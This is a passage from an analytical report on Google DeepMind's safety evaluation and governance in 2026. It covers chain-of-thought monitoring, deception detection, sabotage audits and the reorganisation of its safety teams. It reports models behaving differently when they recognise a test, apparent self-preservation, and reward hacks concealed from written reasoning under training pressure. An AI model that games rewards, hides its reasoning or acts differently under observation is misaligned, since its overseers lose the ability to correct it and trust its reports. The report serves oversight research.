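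Shah answered that another team had run the persuasion study and that he was confident the team wasn't trying to hide anything. He said the cyber test was still being developed. He thought it was good enough to rule out the CCL, but its details were likely to change, and the next report would then have to explain why the results were no longer comparable. On CBRN, he said testers learn from each model where the real dangers might lie, so their threat models and tests improve. He admitted that outsiders can't easily tell this apart from moving the goalposts.

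These answers reflect a narrow idea of what the report is for. Shah sees it mainly as a record that the company has formally judged a model safe to release, and he would put the methods in research papers. When policy specialists told him they valued the detail in Google's reports, he asked whether they had read the more detailed papers, and usually they had not heard of them. He also thinks a score such as 10 out of 12 means little to someone who can't see the questions or how the testers graded the answers.

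Wiblin pointed out that people read model cards when a model launches but mostly don't read papers. Many also treat a company's current openness as the best available guide to how it will act when its models are more dangerous. Shah said he would gladly do things that make models safer, but not "pay costs to signal allegiance to the x-risk safety community". He feared that companies would start advertising the hours they had spent on safety, whether or not the work achieved anything.

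That worry is fair for some demands, but it does not apply to everything Mowshowitz asked for. Google could print the alert threshold beside each score without new research.

### Testing for misalignment

Wiblin says most people in AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals without a massive effort to prevent it. Shah thinks this is plausible but not the default. He does not base that view on the good behaviour of today's models, because people can still follow what those models are doing, and his original worry was about systems too capable for people to oversee.

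The tests his team has built, including the honeypots, therefore have a limited purpose. Shah and Farquhar write that a project in this area is usually important or tractable, but not both.

They consider automated audits tractable. The team's system, Gram, builds on an earlier auditing tool called Petri but focuses on sabotage. The team changed the scenarios to make the transcripts more realistic, so that the findings would be more useful for decisions. Gram also automatically looks for the root cause of any misbehaviour, which matters because the same action can have very different causes. In a separate investigation, the team found that a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself was responding to ambiguous instructions.

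Gemini behaved worse when it recognised a test, which calls for similar care. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better under observation and so look safer than it is. Gemini did the opposite, so a lab can't correct its results on the assumption that every model aware of a test is hiding something.

A reliable deception detector would help, but to show that one works, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model was deceiving anyone. A false statement doesn't prove deception, because the model may be mistaken or playing a role. Researchers can deliberately train a model to deceive, but the detector might then pick up traces of that training that wouldn't exist in a model that became deceptive some other way. Shah and Farquhar think an evaluation that a deceptive model could not fool would be hugely important, but they see no tractable way to build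 one. This is a problem for Shah's position, because the tests he most wants before launch are least reliable for the models that would worry him most.

The team also does research on containing AI agents and on whether models could evade oversight.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

In *The case for reasoning transparency*, Shah and Dragan argue that people can also monitor a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for scheming and deception, and that developers should work to keep this possible. They wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, whose essays do not represent Google's official view.

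Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gives a reason to doubt a model's written reasoning. Researchers slipped hints into questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time. Shah and Farquhar reply that such omissions tend to happen on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing its reasoning down, while the dangerous tasks they have in mind are hard.

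Shah explained the difference in the interview. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes information through a stack of layers, and a later layer cannot send its results back to an earlier one. To use an intermediate result in another long calculation, the model has to write it out and read it back in. Shah calls the number of steps a model can take in sequence without writing anything its "opaque serial depth". He expected it to stay low because training chips are fast when they do many calculations at once, and long sequences of dependent steps would waste that advantage.

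This shows only that models must write out some of their reasoning. Shah expects people to understand it because models learn to reason from human language in pretraining, and later training is too inefficient to teach them a new language soon. His median guess was that monitoring would remain useful for four or five years, longer than many of his colleagues expected.

Dafoe and Dragan take a similar position. Both co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), and Shah was an adviser, according to the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Korbak and colleagues call monitoring promising but imperfect, and ask developers to consider how their decisions could damage it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommended that the industry develop and publish standard tests of how clear,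 coherent and faithful a model's written reasoning is.

Within nine months, there was reason to doubt Shah's forecast. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and coauthors had asked developers to report this sort of change (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

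The new design reportedly loops information through the model's layers more than once, which would let the model take more steps without writing anything. The LessWrong contributor draganover (2026) also gathered evidence, in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text. These findings weaken Shah's reasons for expecting monitoring to last, though neither means that it has stopped working. Redwood Research has proposed that companies regularly report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, using Google DeepMind's measure.

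Google has its own evidence that training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the Gemini 4 Argon safety card's analysis of a small training run that put direct pressure on the chain of thought. The analysis looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in its solutions also became more common. The run was not part of any production model, but it suggests that penalizing bad reasoning can teach a model to leave it out of its chain of thought.

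### Where Dragan and Dafoe stand

Dafoe's clearest statements on evaluation are in papers with many authors. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote with Toby Shevlane and others, argued that developers need to test both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to do harm, and should use the results in decisions about training, deployment and security. All three leaders helped write *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. It found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

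None of this conflicts directly with Shah's position, because he objects to tying capability tests to each launch, not to running the tests. The joint papers don't show whether Dafoe or Dragan shares that objection or his dislike of commitments.

According to Shah, Dragan now co-leads Gemini post-training, the stage at which he thinks a model's tendencies can change most abruptly. She is also his manager. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he takes it to her, and if she agrees, she raises it one level higher and recommends against the launch. She is therefore well placed to fix a problem, but she may also be judging objections to a model she helped train.

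## The 2026 reorganisation and who oversees evaluation now

Dragan can recommend against a launch, but the decision belongs to people above her, and Google changed that leadership on 5 August 2026. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer products, but they did not mention safety testing.

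### A new head for the lab

Kavukcuoglu will have the final say on the lab's major decisions, a Google spokesperson told Reuters (Cai, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Those decisions presumably include launches, although the lab's Launch Review forum formally approves them and Pichai can still overrule his staff.

For Gemini, the change may be smaller than the titles suggest. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier. Two said Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. So a serious safety objection to a Gemini model would probably have reached Kavukcuoglu even before August. The bigger difference is that Hassabis, who helped lead the 2025 update of the Frontier Safety Framework, no longer runs the lab. He says he will keep advising Kavukcuoglu,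 who does not have to follow the advice.

Kavukcuoglu took over a lab that was behind schedule. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model had missed three deadlines by 10 August. Cai's sources attributed the delay to weak performance in areas such as coding, not to safety tests. The delay still adds to the pressure on testers to work quickly, which Shah had complained about.

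Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told hundreds of employees in April that the lab had to move faster. He holds no executive post, but one of Cai's sources said he had used his influence to push resources toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention. If Brin's push succeeds, Gemini will get closer to the Critical Capability Levels for AI research, and the testers' judgment there will matter much more than it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

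Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Some employees also noticed that Kavukcuoglu did not get Hassabis's title of chief executive, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Google denied that power was moving from London to its California headquarters, and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But research autonomy doesn't settle much about evaluation, because a lab can choose its own research topics while its parent company decides when to release a model.

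### The responsibility team leaves the lab

On 6 August Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a staff meeting that several nontechnical teams would move from the lab into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources. Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, citing an internal email, reported that the AI responsibility team of about 90 people would go to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy (summarised in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, 2026). The move was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

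This team tests models for CBRN risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, so "nontechnical" is a poor label for it, if Google did classify it that way. Its CBRN results presumably inform decisions about whether Google can release a model.

Other safety teams, covering model behaviour, privacy and security, were to stay in the lab, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. The article is an unsigned summary and deserves limited weight, but it fits what Dragan and Shah have published since, which is mainly about model behaviour.

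Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which also draws on the Journal's story, reports that team members feared for the independence of their research and their ability to detect threats. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to work out what to test for. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the lab, but Google refused.

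Access to the developers matters, for example, when the lab relies on CBRN tests of an earlier version, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro. A tester then has to know what the developers have changed since those tests, and probably learns some of this by working near them. A tester in another division can still get the information, but may have to know what to ask for.

Leaving the lab puts the team further from the people who want to ship Gemini, which could in principle make its findings more independent. But global affairs staff try to influence how governments regulate AI, and a government might act on a finding that Gemini is close to helping someone build a weapon. The team would face pressure from global affairs instead of from the lab, and would lose some access.

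Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Helen King, who heads the team, said its focus would not change and that it would keep its model access, computing and staffing. These assurances address the practical complaints more directly than the one about independence, because a team can keep these resources while its managers become more cautious about what it writes.

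The refused transfers can support either side. Google may have refused them to keep the team's expertise together, which would be consistent with King's promise about staffing. But the refusals also meant that researchers who thought they could no longer do the job properly had to stay in it or leave the company.

Google's earlier reasoning also counts against the move. When Pichai moved other teams into the lab in 2024, he wanted them close to the people building the models. That reason seems to apply to CBRN testing in 2026 too, and Google doesn't explain in its published statement why it no longer holds. Google does have some precedent for testing outside the lab, in its central Trust and Safety group.

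The Gemini 4 Argon safety report, with its longer CBRN chapter, came out about a month after the planned move, so the published work did not obviously collapse. This is weak evidence about the move's effect, though, because the team could have done much of the testing beforehand. Reports on later models should be more informative, particularly if they show how soon the testers got each version.

Staff had already lost a bigger argument that year over military use of Gemini. In April Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use the model on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees later asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, resigned in June over the deal. Nolan reported that Turner had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as an ally. Dean left in August to start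 a company. London staff began a union drive in May, but Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. Although none of this concerned evaluation directly, it suggests that internal objections had limited force by the time the responsibility team raised its own.

### Where the three leaders are now

Dragan and Shah both appear to have stayed. They published their DeepMind Institute essay in September, and Dragan co-wrote Google's account of its safety work on Argon in October. Dragan was Shah's manager in December 2025 and presumably still is.

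Dragan's reporting line is less certain. She most likely reports to Kavukcuoglu, directly or through another manager, because he oversees model development, which includes her work on Gemini post-training. If so, he is responsible both for releasing Gemini and for hearing the main internal case against releasing it. Hassabis had both duties when he ran the lab, but he was less involved in Gemini's daily progress.

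Dafoe's position is harder to establish because his most recent known title does not show where his group sits after the reorganisation. Google seems to have separated technical work from policy work, and Dafoe does both. Capability testing is technical and would naturally stay in the lab, while strategy and policy are closer to the work of global affairs.

Lawfare's undated biography *Owen Larter* lists Larter as head of policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind. Dafoe's group and the policy staff therefore seem to have had separate leaders, which makes it less likely that a transfer of one automatically included the other. Pichai and Hassabis did not mention Dafoe's group in their memos, nor did Cai or Nolan in their accounts of the reorganisation, so its current place in the company remains unconfirmed.

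*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), published in late August, does not include any of the three in its list of departures. That is only slight evidence that they have stayed, because the list covers prominent researchers and founders of start-ups. The article also cites the data company Zeki, which found that the lab hired about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the past 12 months went to Anthropic. Zeki did not report safety researchers separately, so it's unclear how far the trend affects the teams that test Gemini.

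Lila Ibrahim and King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the reorganisation changed that. If King moved with her team and kept the post, one of the council's two leaders now works in global affairs. That would give the council some distance from the lab whose projects it reviews, but it would also involve the company's lobbying division in the review.

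The council's standard has also changed. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Even with the same members, the council could now approve a project that the old principles ruled out.

### What Google owes under the White House Accord

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

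These dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September. The Accord is broader than its name suggests, because "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

Google already has several internal safety teams, so it should find it easy to form one, but which team it chooses matters more. Shah's team has the deepest expertise in misalignment but only an advisory role in launches. Dragan's organisation is closer to Gemini but helps build it. If Google gave the job to the responsibility team, the safety team it presented to the White House would be part of the same division that handles its lobbying there. It is unclear whether Google has chosen a team or an auditor.

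Google also has to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the company against. Cotra gave a similar warning about loss-of-control risk.

The phrase "internal controls" suggests that auditors may concentrate on procedure, such as who signed off on a release and whether staff followed the company's own rules. That would be useful at Google, given how little the Frontier Safety Framework reveals about who decides. But it would fall well short of the expert oversight Shah wants, because an auditor could confirm that the right executive approved a CBRN assessment without knowing whether the assessment was any good.

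Outsiders could judge that themselves if the lab published its methods in research papers, as Shah prefers. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work on generative AI. According to Nolan's summary of that report, the new rules made it harder to publish research that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. The lab said it remained committed to publishing. Even so, six months would be a long wait for anyone trying to check a safety report, because Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only four weeks after Gemini 4 Argon.
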